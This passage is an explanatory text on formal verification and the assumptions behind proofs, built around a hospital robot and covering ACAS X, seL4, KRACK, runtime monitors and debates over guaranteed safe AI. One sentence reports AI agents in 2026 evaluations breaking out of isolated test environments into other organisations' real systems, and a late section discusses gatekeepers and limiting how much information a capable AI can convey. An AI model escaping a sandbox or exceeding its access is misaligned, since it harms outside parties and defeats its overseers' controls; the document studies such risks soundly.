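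A *bounded disturbance* is an outside influence that can take any value within stated limits and change at any time. Suppose a nurse may walk towards the robot at up to 1.5 m/s. In the worst case allowed by the bound on its brakes, the robot takes 0.5 + 2/1.5 = 1.83 seconds to stop and travels 2.33 m. The nurse can walk 2.75 m in that time, so the robot has to start reacting when she is at least 5.08 m away. If she might instead run at 5 m/s, the distance is 11.5 m. (She can still walk into the robot after it has stopped, so the specification should only require that the robot isn't moving when they touch.)

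### Contracts between components

The bound on braking is a claim about one component, which another component relies on. An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component needs from its surroundings and what it provides in return. The robot could have two:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | a dry floor, a load of at most 40 kg, a speed of at most 2 m/s | braking of at least 1.5 m/s² within 0.5 seconds of an obstacle coming into view |
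| Driving program | the brakes' guarantee | a speed of at most 2 m/s, and at least 2.33 m of clear view ahead |

Together, the contracts imply that the robot doesn't hit parked objects, provided that the floor is dry and the load is at most 40 kg. Neither component guarantees these two conditions, so they remain assumptions of the whole proof, and the hospital can make somebody responsible for each. If the hospital later fits different brakes, an engineer only has to check that they satisfy the same contract. But a contract lists only the assumptions that somebody thought of. If the supplier never tested the brakes on a wet floor, their contract may not list a dry floor as an assumption.

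Contracts can also be circular. For example, the brakes work if the driving program limits the speed, and the program can limit the speed only if the brakes work. Both statements are true of a robot that is speeding downhill with failed brakes, so they don't prove that the brakes work or that the speed stays limited. The usual remedy is to make each guarantee at a given moment depend only on what the other component did earlier. The proof can then start from a stationary robot with working brakes and proceed by induction over time.

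### Collision warnings for aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to warn pilots who are on course to collide with another aircraft. It tells the pilot, for example, to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or not to descend. The advice comes mainly from a table of scores, which the designers computed by weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary warnings. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, considered the table too large to verify directly, and instead took three steps:

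1. For each advisory, they worked out a *safe region*, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory prevents a near collision. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.
2. They used a theorem prover to show that aircraft starting in a safe region never have a near collision in their model.
3. They compared the safe regions with the advice in the table.

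To build a safe region, the researchers considered every path the pilot might fly while following the advisory. If the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot may climb faster, so the possible paths include every path above the slowest permitted climb. The other aircraft is safe if it always stays below these paths or to the side of them, with enough clearance.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the theorem for a basic version of the model. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

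(init ∧ safe) → [((advisory; ?safe ∪ skip); acceleration; motion)*] no collision

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". In each round, ACAS X either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test "safe", or keeps the old one ("skip"). The pilot then chooses an acceleration and the aircraft move. The star allows any number of rounds. If the aircraft start in a safe region and the constants in "init" are sensible, no run leads to a collision.

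The full model rests on these assumptions:

| Part of the encounter | What the model allows |
|---|---|
| Pilot's reaction time | up to 5 seconds, or 3 if the advisory strengthens an earlier one |
| Vertical acceleration before the pilot reacts | up to g/3 in either direction |
| Vertical acceleration afterwards | at least g/4 towards the advised rate, or g/3 for a strengthened advisory |
| Horizontal path of the pilot's own aircraft | a straight line at constant speed |
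| Path of the other aircraft | a straight line at constant speed, with no reaction |
| Sensors | exact positions and speeds |

The assumptions about the pilot are fairly generous bounds. Under them, an aircraft in level flight could accelerate downward at g/3 for five seconds after its pilot is told to climb, losing about 134 feet. But the model allows only straight flight paths and perfect sensors. The researchers justify the straight paths by noting that "most planes, most of the time, fly in straight lines", which is the usual justification for a default. If the other aircraft turns, the theorem doesn't apply.

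In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), the same researchers first checked 4,461,600 head-on encounters, assuming that pilots react immediately. About 1 per cent (44,306) fell outside the safe region for the advisory given. In 11,524 of these, the aircraft were too close for any advisory to help, but in the other 32,782 a different advisory would have been safe.

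They then checked nearly all of the 648.6 billion points in a newer version of the table. With a 3-second reaction time, 15.2 billion points (2.3 per cent) were counterexamples, meaning that the table's advice failed the test and another advisory would have passed. With an immediate reaction, the share was 2.4 per cent. The remaining points shouldn't all be counted as safe, because they include points where no advisory would have passed. The percentages also don't measure how often real flights are at risk, because the points form a grid rather than a sample of air traffic.

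In one counterexample, the two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's aircraft is climbing at the same rate. If neither changed course, they would pass with about 1,000 feet of vertical separation. But the pilot follows the table's advice not to climb and levels off, and about 20 seconds later the other aircraft passes within 67 feet vertically. The researchers traced the advice largely to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, which the developers then began improving.

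Many other counterexamples are false alarms. The model assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory indefinitely, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice as the encounter develops. The system also sometimes delays a warning to avoid disturbing the pilot unnecessarily. The researchers sorted the billions of counterexamples into categories and turned them into simulation tests to help the developers find the real problems.

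The check could also miss dangers between grid points, where ACAS X interpolates the scores and can select an advisory that isn't the best at any neighbouring point. The researchers' theorem covers these positions, but they compared it with the table only at the grid points.

Later work relaxed some of these limits. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) uses *hybrid games*, in which the two pilots make decisions independently, instead of a model in which one actor makes every choice. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, and presents a method that automatically derives explicit formulas for safe regions.

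### Bounds too wide to use

After the accident on the wet floor, the hospital could lower its bound on braking. The table shows how fast the robot may then drive if it can see 2.5 m ahead:

| Guaranteed braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 2.6 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.8 m/s² | 1.6 m/s |
| 0.1 m/s² | 0.6 m/s |
| none | 0 |

Allowing for a wet floor slows the robot relatively little. But if the modeller excludes no possibility, not even total brake failure, the only robot that can be proved never to hit a trolley is one that never moves, and Ana doesn't get her medicine. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and from some positions no advisory prevents a near collision.

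A modeller can sometimes get a useful proof by splitting one wide bound into several narrower ones. The robot could drive at 2 m/s in corridors that staff keep dry and at 1.6 m/s near the sinks. The proof then relies on the robot locating itself correctly.

Changing the ward may be better than widening or splitting the bound. A rough floor coating could keep braking above 1.5 m/s² even when the floor is wet, just as a lock on the tray makes it more credible that a drug can leave the tray in only a few ways. The hospital still has to test the coating with a heavy load and worn brakes together, since a bound measured under each condition separately may not hold when both occur.

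### Analysers that are unsound on purpose

A program analysis is *sound* if its results cover every possible run of the program, but tools may give up soundness when over-approximation becomes impractical. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that false alarms are generally better than missed errors if a tool can't avoid both. But most practical tools miss some errors. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that didn't deliberately make unsound choices.

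Their main example is `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs text as code. The text may come from a user or a website, so a sound analysis has to assume it could do almost anything. After one such call, the analysis can establish very little about the program, and tracking all the possibilities can make it too slow to use. Many tools therefore treat `eval` as doing nothing unless they can work out the text in advance.

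Livshits and colleagues call an analysis *soundy* if it covers most of a language soundly but deliberately ignores a few difficult features that experts know about. In Java, these often include *reflection*, which lets a program choose at run time which code to execute. An analysis that ignores reflection can miss much of a large program.

A soundy analysis is an over-approximation that still relies on a default. On the ward, an equivalent model would allow for every possible movement of the robot and the nurses but assume that visitors do nothing, because visitors are hard to model. The proof would look thorough but omit one of the more likely causes of an accident.

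Livshits and colleagues defend such tools because many users don't need soundness. A programmer looking for bugs benefits from each one the tool finds, even if it misses others. They exclude program verifiers from this argument, so it doesn't cover a proof that the robot never harms anyone. They also object to unstated shortcuts, and want researchers to name the features they ignore and measure how much ignoring them matters. Calling an analysis "sound except for `eval`" means little when almost every large JavaScript program uses `eval`. When Livshits and colleagues asked experts how often C and C++ programs use features that analysts commonly ignore, nobody could name a reliable survey.

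Soundness is more practical for narrower tasks. According to Cousot's overview, industry has used tools that produce few or no false alarms for specific families of programs and properties. The robot's braking controller could be a good candidate for such a tool, because engineers can write it without features like `eval`. The software that recognises people in camera images is much harder to analyse.

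### Learned world models and their errors

Writing bounds by hand is impractical for a complicated environment, so some researchers want AI agents to learn a world model from experience and have a program verify it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for this but reports no new experiments. The learned model groups the agent's observations into a smaller set of abstract states. Its *abstraction error* measures how much the model's probabilities and rewards differ from those of the real environment. Delgrange writes that recent research has shown how to learn models whose abstraction error can be measured.

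A measured error is a weaker result than containment, which means that the model allows everything that can really happen in *every* state. A statistical bound typically means that the error is probably small on average, over states like those in the data. Suppose the hospital records 1,000 emergency stops in the main corridor, and braking never falls below 1.5 m/s². If the stops are independent and representative, the hospital can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that braking falls below that level in less than about 0.3 per cent of stops. But a rate of 0.3 per cent would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one such failure in the next 1,000 stops.

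An average can also hide large errors in rare states. If the robot uses a shortcut in one of every 10,000 steps, and the largest possible error per step is 1, then completely wrong predictions about the shortcut add only 0.0001 to the average error. But the planner may choose the shortcut because the model wrongly predicts that it is fast and safe. The robot would then drive through it on every round, so the old average would no longer apply.

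Delgrange gives a similar example. An agent that delivers packages in a warehouse trains mostly in the main corridor, then finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts the agent has never seen drive through it. According to Delgrange, current estimates of abstraction error often assume that the data come from a fixed distribution or that the agent has explored every state, and neither assumption holds while the agent is still changing its behaviour. Delgrange proposes updating the estimates as the agent gathers data and marking poorly explored routes as uncertified.

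*Safe policy improvement*, a method that Delgrange wants to extend, comes closer to over-approximation. The agent keeps a set of all models consistent with its data, and changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement under every model in the set. Many models fit the data for a route the agent has hardly used, so it usually keeps to the old route. But the set contains the real environment only with a certain probability. The models may also share a list of states, and if that list has no state for a forklift collision, none of them can predict one. Delgrange adds that existing versions need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments.

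The same paper proposes that language models write new world models as programs when an agent enters unfamiliar surroundings. A verifier would check each program against the specification, and the language model would fix any faults. Passing this check shows that a program satisfies the specification, but not that it allows everything that can happen in the warehouse. The agent would find that out by acting on the program and collecting more data, so the forklift would have to drive into the shortcut.

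Measurements establish containment only if the modeller adds a premise about the places and conditions that nobody measured. For example, if technicians test the brakes at every metre of a corridor, the premise might be that braking never varies by more than 0.2 m/s² between neighbouring test points. This would justify a lower bound of 1.5 m/s² if every measurement was at least 1.7 m/s² and the floor doesn't change after the test. The modeller has no such premise for a shortcut where nobody has tested the brakes or watched the traffic, so the robot should stay out of it.

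## Checking the assumptions outside the proof

The braking proof assumes a deceleration of at least 1.5 m/s², and the allergy proof assumes that the table is complete for the interviewed patients. An *assumption list* records every premise that a proof uses but can't establish, so that someone can check it.

A false assumption may concern the environment (everything around the verified part, including other software), the specification (what the theorem claims) or the tools (the programs that check the proof and build the system).

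### The assumptions of seL4

seL4 is the kernel of an operating system, the core program that controls memory and keeps other programs apart. Its developers have proved its C code correct and, for some types of processor, its binary code too. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what these proofs take for granted:

| Assumption | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Some 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct | manual review |
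| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct state | manual review, and a proof for an earlier version |
| The code that manages caches and address translation doesn't change what the kernel does | manual review; the proofs state the assumption in formal logic |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | running it within its operating conditions |
| Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs | proofs of the conditions that the developers think are necessary |
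| No other device corrupts memory by accessing it directly | verifying the drivers of such devices, or leaving the devices out |
| The hardware model includes every channel through which secrets can leak | nothing, since the developers know it is false |

The entry on memory behaviour involves a small qualification problem. The prover checks each condition the developers wrote down, but not whether they wrote down all the necessary ones. They admit that "you have to trust us" on that point.

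The entry on secrets is false but useful. The confidentiality proof is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, which don't include the timing of operations. A user worried about timing attacks therefore knows that the proof doesn't help.

Assumptions can also be removed from the list. On some processors, users no longer have to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool verifies its output. But users have to add their own assumption that the proofs cover the configuration they run. According to seL4's overview of the proofs, some properties are not available on every platform and configuration.

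### A list for the robot

To write such a list, the modeller can start by deleting the premises in the proof file one at a time and rerunning the proof. If the proof still succeeds, it doesn't need that premise. The modeller then goes through every point where the verified program receives information or sends a command, and writes down what the program requires there. Each entry should be a testable claim, such as "braking never falls below 1.5 m/s² with a 40 kg load".

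The hospital can prove some of the entries and measure others while the robot runs. For the rest, it can only collect evidence and argue that they are probably true:

| Assumption | Treatment | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The program checks for allergies before every delivery | prove | a proof about the program's code |
| The compiled program does what the source code says | prove | a verified compiler |
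| The load is at most 40 kg | measure | a scale under the tray |
| Braking is at least 1.5 m/s² | measure | speed and distance sensors |
| The table lists every allergy of the interviewed patients | argue | second interviews with a sample of patients |
| A drug can leave the tray only in the listed ways | argue | a lock, and a review of incident reports |
| The verifier accepts only valid proofs | argue | attempts to make it accept a false claim |

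How each assumption is treated depends partly on the equipment. Without a scale, the hospital can only argue that nurses don't overload the robot. The list should also name someone responsible for each assumption and specify what the robot does if that assumption turns out to be false.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers. They read the code and ran it with a tool that duplicated, dropped and reordered network messages and caused disk errors. They also checked whether a bug in one system occurred in the others.

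They found 16 bugs:

| False assumption about | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the environment | 11 | Verdi's code expected a single read from the network to return a whole request |
| the specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| the tools | 3 | a build program reported success after the prover had crashed |

The environment bugs mostly came from the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, regularly saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Another bug crashed a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory, which the proof didn't model.

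To demonstrate the gap in IronFleet's specification, the researchers changed seven lines of code so that the server no longer recognised repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't include recognising repeated requests. But on the ward, carrying out an order twice could mean a double dose, so the hospital would need this property whether or not its absence counts as a bug.

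Two of the tool bugs together made IronFleet's verification accept every program, even one that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. The build program read only the first message about the result, which reported no errors. The faults that led tools to accept bad programs were all in scripts and error handling, not in the core code for reasoning about proofs.

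Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in how the verified systems implemented their protocols, the rules by which servers agree on the data, in more than eight months of searching. They found 12 such bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the result suggests that verification worked well on what it covered.

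Their test tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs, and the hospital can adapt the methods:

- Remove the allergy check from the robot's program and rerun the proof. If it still succeeds, the specification is too weak.
- Give the verifier a false claim, such as "the robot never moves", on the same computer that builds the real program.
- Send the same order twice, and cut the power while the robot is saving a record.

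The hospital should check that test orders can't reach the real pharmacy before sending any. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed AI evaluations in which agents broke into other organisations' real systems from test environments that should have been isolated.

### Testing a verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler disagreed with the majority, it was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

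One of these was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's behaviour. Six of its bugs were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source code for the verified stages. In one case, the compiled program evaluated −1 ≤ 1 as false. The false assumption was about the verified stages' environment, namely that unverified code would give them correct input. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to part of the front end.

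Two other bugs came from another false assumption about the environment, this time in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model omitted this limit, and CompCert generated the value −44,432, which doesn't fit. The developers had expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to catch such values, and it did, but they should have listed that expectation as an assumption.

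Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, where most optimisation takes place, though they found some in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested. After about six years of processor time, they could no longer make CompCert's development version produce wrong code. This is strong evidence that CompCert correctly compiles the parts of C that Csmith used, but Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, which a braking controller would probably need. If a hospital compiles the robot's program with CompCert, any remaining bug would make an assumption about the tools false.

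### A proof that left out when to install a key

When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 researchers proved that this handshake keeps the key private and confirms the identity of both sides. Vanhoef's 2017 paper *Key Reinstallation Attacks* described an attack on the handshake that contradicts neither result.

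The device numbers the packets it encrypts, and the encryption is secure only if it never uses the same number twice with the same key. The attack makes it repeat numbers:

1. The device receives message 3, replies with message 4 and installs the key. It starts numbering its packets from 1.
2. The attacker blocks message 4, so the access point assumes that message 3 got lost and sends it again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time, as the Wi-Fi standard requires, and starts numbering from 1 again.
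4. The attacker now has different packets with the same key and number, and can use them to decrypt data.

With the most common encryption method, the attacker can decrypt and replay packets but can't forge them, while two other methods also allow forgery. Vanhoef reported that every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some variant of the attack. Windows and iOS resisted this version because they ignored the repeated message, contrary to the standard, but a related attack on another handshake worked against them.

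The false assumption concerned the specification. The 2005 proof established that the key stays private but didn't model when a device installs it. A separate proof covered the encryption method, on the condition that numbers never repeat. Both proofs were valid, but neither established that the handshake guaranteed this condition. A modeller who combines two proofs should therefore check whether the results of each include the conditions of the other, and add any missing conditions to the assumption list.

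The first repairs were incomplete. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) showed in *Release the Kraken* that an attacker could still make devices reinstall the key for group messages by combining two features of the standard. They concluded that a formal model of the whole standard would help secure it.

### Checking the model while the robot runs

Tests run before a round can't detect a floor that gets wet an hour later. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to use a verified model to derive a test that checks during operation whether the system still behaves as the model allows.

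ModelPlex checks whether some run of the model leads from the previous sensor reading to the current one. If every pair of consecutive readings passes, the whole sequence is a possible run of the model. The safety theorem establishes that every run of the model is safe, so it applies to this sequence. Checking the safety property itself, such as "the robot hasn't hit anything", would be simpler, but it would detect a collision only once it had happened.

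To derive the test, a theorem prover tries to prove in advance that such a run exists for any two readings. The attempt fails because some pairs of readings don't fit the model, but it leaves a set of unproved arithmetic conditions on the readings. These conditions become the test, so the robot only has to insert the numbers from its readings.

For the robot's brakes, let v be the speed and d the distance to the trolley at one reading, and v⁺ and d⁺ the values t seconds later. Suppose that braking is constant between readings and that the robot is still moving at the second one. The readings fit the model if some braking rate b of at least 1.5 m/s² explains them:

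∃b (b ≥ 1.5 ∧ v⁺ = v − bt ∧ d⁺ = d − vt + ½bt²)

The robot doesn't measure b, but the equation for speed gives b = (v − v⁺)/t. Substituting this removes b from the test:

v − v⁺ ≥ 1.5t ∧ d⁺ = d − ½(v + v⁺)t

The robot must have lost enough speed, and the distance it covered must match its average speed. Suppose it starts braking at 2 m/s, 1.5 m from the trolley, and takes a reading 0.1 seconds later. It should have lost at least 0.15 m/s:

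| Floor | Speed | Distance to trolley | Speed lost | Fits the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry, braking at 1.6 m/s² | 1.84 m/s | 1.308 m | 0.16 m/s | yes |
| wet, braking at 0.8 m/s² | 1.92 m/s | 1.304 m | 0.08 m/s | no |

This is a *model monitor*. A *controller monitor* checks each command before it reaches the motors. The robot's controller monitor would allow a command to keep driving at 2 m/s only if at least 2.33 m ahead is clear. Otherwise, it would replace the command with one to brake. Because the monitor blocks unsafe commands, the hospital can use a driving program that nobody has verified.

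In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) turned verified models into executable controllers with monitors of this kind and tested them on ordinary robot hardware. They used three provers and checked one with another to reduce the assumptions about tools. Safety then depended mainly on whether the physical environment matched the model, and the monitors checked for this match.

### Alarms that come too late

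On the wet floor, the monitor raises the alarm only 0.1 seconds after the robot starts to brake. But the robot needs 2.3 m to stop and has only 1.3 m, so it still hits the trolley.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, explain that a monitor can replace a bad command before it has any effect, whereas a departure from the model becomes visible only through its physical effects. They prove that a fallback action keeps the system safe in both cases. For a departure from the model, the proof has the fallback take over at the last reading that passed the test, but the monitor can't detect the departure until the next reading.

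A third test, the *prediction monitor*, leaves a margin for this. It checks whether the system would still be safe at the next reading if its behaviour departed from the model by a limited amount. Suppose the modeller allows for braking of only 0.8 m/s² for half a second. From 2 m/s, the robot travels 0.9 m in that time and slows to 1.6 m/s, and then needs another 0.85 m to stop at the normal minimum braking of 1.5 m/s². It must therefore start braking 1.75 m from the trolley instead of 1.33 m. But if the whole corridor is wet, the robot needs 2.5 m to stop, so this margin is too small.

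The margin is another assumption for the list. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that nobody can guarantee safety if the real system can differ from the model by any amount. The hospital could instead make the robot test its brakes at the start of each corridor, where a failed test does no harm, but the floor may still be wet further along.

### What the sensors miss

A monitor is limited to what its sensors measure, and sensors have errors. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.05 m/s, the difference between two readings may be wrong by 0.1 m/s. The wet floor's loss of 0.08 m/s could then be measured as 0.18 m/s, which passes the test. To detect the wet floor reliably without false alarms on a dry one, the monitor has to compare readings about 0.3 seconds apart, and the robot travels more than half a metre in that time.

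A sensor can also measure the wrong thing. If the robot calculates its speed from the rotation of its wheels, and the wheels lock on the wet floor, the speed reading drops to zero and satisfies the speed condition while the robot is still sliding. The distance condition reveals the fault if a separate sensor measures the distance to the trolley. If the robot had stopped within 0.1 seconds, it would still be 1.4 m away, but the sensor shows about 1.3 m.

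Monitoring doesn't help with the allergy table, because no sensor on the robot can detect whether Dev is allergic to penicillin. The first measurable sign would be his reaction to the drug. The table's completeness therefore has to remain an assumption that the hospital can only argue for.

### Fallbacks with their own preconditions

When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot switches to a fallback action. Its obvious fallback is to brake, but on the wet floor the alarm means the brakes are weaker than the proof assumed. The robot can still brake, but the proof no longer shows that it will stop in time. Swerving would require a clear path to the side and enough grip to turn.

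Fallbacks for faulty sensors have similar conditions. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a controller plans an emergency course in advance and follows it if a monitor detects that its perception system has failed. The safety guarantee requires a set of safe states in which the system can remain using only its backup measurements. If the hospital robot's camera fails, for example, its fallback can't depend on the camera to find a safe place to stop. The guarantee also requires that the monitor has not missed an earlier fault.

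Engineers usually write a fallback separately for each system, according to *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025). The paper describes how to generate one automatically. A program inserts the current measurements into the conditions that the verified controller places on its commands, and a solver looks for a command that satisfies them. This saves work and helps when the driving program proposes an unsafe command. But the solver's command is safe only according to the model, so it is little help when the alarm means that the model is wrong.

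When a drug is in doubt, the delivery robot has an easier fallback. It can keep the drawer locked and call a nurse. This still assumes that the lock works, a nurse is free to come and the patient can safely wait for the dose, so the assumption list should include all three.

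## Judging the world model behind an AI safety guarantee

The hospital can write out its assumptions because its robot has one job on one ward. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same kind of guarantee for far more capable AI systems, an approach they call *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Critics doubt the world model most, because it would have to account for everything relevant that such a system might cause.

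### What the proponents claim

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that building AI systems to provably satisfy human requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. They hold that formal systems can precisely model the behaviour of "physical, digital, and social systems", and that people can then define guardrails on what actions may occur. Even if nobody understood how an AI worked, people could require it to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, and a simple program could check the proof.

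Tegmark and Omohundro are also among the authors of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which claims less. It accepts that guaranteed safe AI may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees, since researchers might instead extract a readable policy from an AI system and prove things about that. It also grades world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
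|---|---|
| 0 | none; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | a learned model that generates causal models, which people can test against scientific ones |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | models that somebody has proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
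| 5 | none; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

One system can mix levels, with a strong model of its sensors, for example, and a weaker one of the people around it.

Even at a higher level, the modeller has to decide what is absent. A level 4 model of the ward might derive the robot's stopping distance from the physics of rubber on a wet floor, but physics doesn't entail that the floor is dry or that the spare bed is empty. At level 5 the modeller assumes nothing about the surroundings, so the theorem can hardly be about patients, though it can be about the system's own outputs. For example, it can state that a program never issues a certain command.

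Dalrymple and colleagues don't think a guarantee needs a fully accurate model. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and accurate, so they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check them all. They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

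Approving fewer steps at a time makes each proof easier, but that alone doesn't reduce the risk from a wrong model. Ten approvals for 100 steps each leave as many chances for the model to be wrong as one approval for 1,000 steps. Renewing an approval reduces that risk only if somebody uses the renewal to check the model for errors.

They also argue that good enough models must be possible. The most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and if the world is predictable enough for that, it should be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI system can cause harm with a single plan that works, and can adjust it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan. The system's own knowledge of the world may also be in a form that no person can audit.

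### Objections and replies

Critics start from the difference between symbols and the physical things they represent. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain faults, but they did not verify that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, only about a fifth of the risk comes from software.

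Defenders reply that the model doesn't have to be exact, only an over-approximation. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature. This answers the claim that a proof about the world needs a perfect copy of it. But it doesn't show that anyone can build a model loose enough to be true and tight enough for the proof to succeed. Some critics think this is infeasible for any interesting property of a powerful AI system. The aircraft collision proof had to assume straight flight paths, and an aircraft is much easier to model than a society.

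A second dispute is about physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible and points out that the next revision of physics might make a proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories seem completely accurate in some domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those domains. They note, for example, that quantum gravity appears irrelevant to today's AI systems.

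That seems a good answer about the fundamental laws. The difficulty is in getting from those laws to a model of the ward. Engineers base most of their models of friction, fluids and materials on measurements at the scale they care about rather than deriving them from particle physics, and each model works only in a certain range. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that producing and verifying level 4 models would be immensely complex computationally.

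Several other objections have shorter answers:

| Objection | Reply | Does the reply answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can collect enough data. A map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. | The model can cover a range of starting states. | Yes, where a wide range still permits a proof. The robot needs the nurse's top speed, not a map of her brain. |
| Nobody can reason about the billions of numbers inside a large AI model. | The proof is about the system's outputs and their effects. | Yes, if a verifier checks each output before anyone acts on it. |
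| Monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. | Monitors check whether the world still fits the model. | Yes, though it confirms that the guarantee is conditional. |
| A buyer can't tell whether the proof describes the machine on the bench. | Cryptography can tie a certificate to a particular system. | Partly. Somebody still has to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. |

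Critics also complain that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the method works, but powerful general AI systems to argue that it matters. Defenders partly concede this, replying that they don't claim to solve every AI risk, but that many narrow applications, especially in critical infrastructure, could together do a lot of good. That is a reasonable case for funding the research, but it falls well short of what Tegmark and Omohundro claimed.

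### Allowing for anything a person might think

The hardest question from critics is how to over-approximate human psychology. A person's movement is fairly easy to bound, and the robot's braking proof did so by assuming a maximum walking speed for a nurse, but it is harder to bound how she will react to language.

Suppose the robot can send text messages, and the specification forbids it to talk a nurse into giving Dev penicillin. In an obviously sound model, the nurse could do anything she is physically capable of after reading any message. Even "Lift 2 is out of order" couldn't be cleared, because in the model she might respond by giving Dev penicillin, so only a robot that never writes to anybody would pass.

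To clear the message about the lift as safe, the modeller needs a premise that rules out some reactions. Psychological findings are mostly averages, which don't limit what one tired nurse might do after reading an unusual message. A system that searches for persuasive messages would also tend to find exceptions to those averages.

Defenders largely accept this. They consider the approach unsuited to making chatbots safe or to problems that depend on what particular individuals choose to do, and better suited to electrical grids and supply chains. They propose restricting what a very capable AI system can communicate. If a question has exactly one correct answer, and the system must prove that its answer is correct and that no other is, it can only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information.

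The restriction is clever, but information still accumulates across answers. A thousand questions allow up to 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of ordinary text, and the timing of the answers could convey more. Most useful tasks also have many acceptable answers, such as choosing a safe route through a hospital or designing a drug trial.

The designer can sometimes avoid modeling human psychology by limiting what people can do. If a ward's drug cabinet contains no penicillin, no message can persuade a nurse to take penicillin from it. The proof holds whatever the nurse thinks, but it covers only that cabinet. For an AI system that talks freely with people, no published answer to the critics' question would support a proof.

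### ARIA's programme and other recent work

Critics have asked for a demonstration, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to provide one with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

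The first applications involved the physical world. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes two of nine projects. One team planned to develop safety specifications and test problems for AI agents that coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. The other planned to use probabilistic models to check AI tools for managing business processes.

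ARIA then stopped a call for a team to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections, for example between parts of a power grid.

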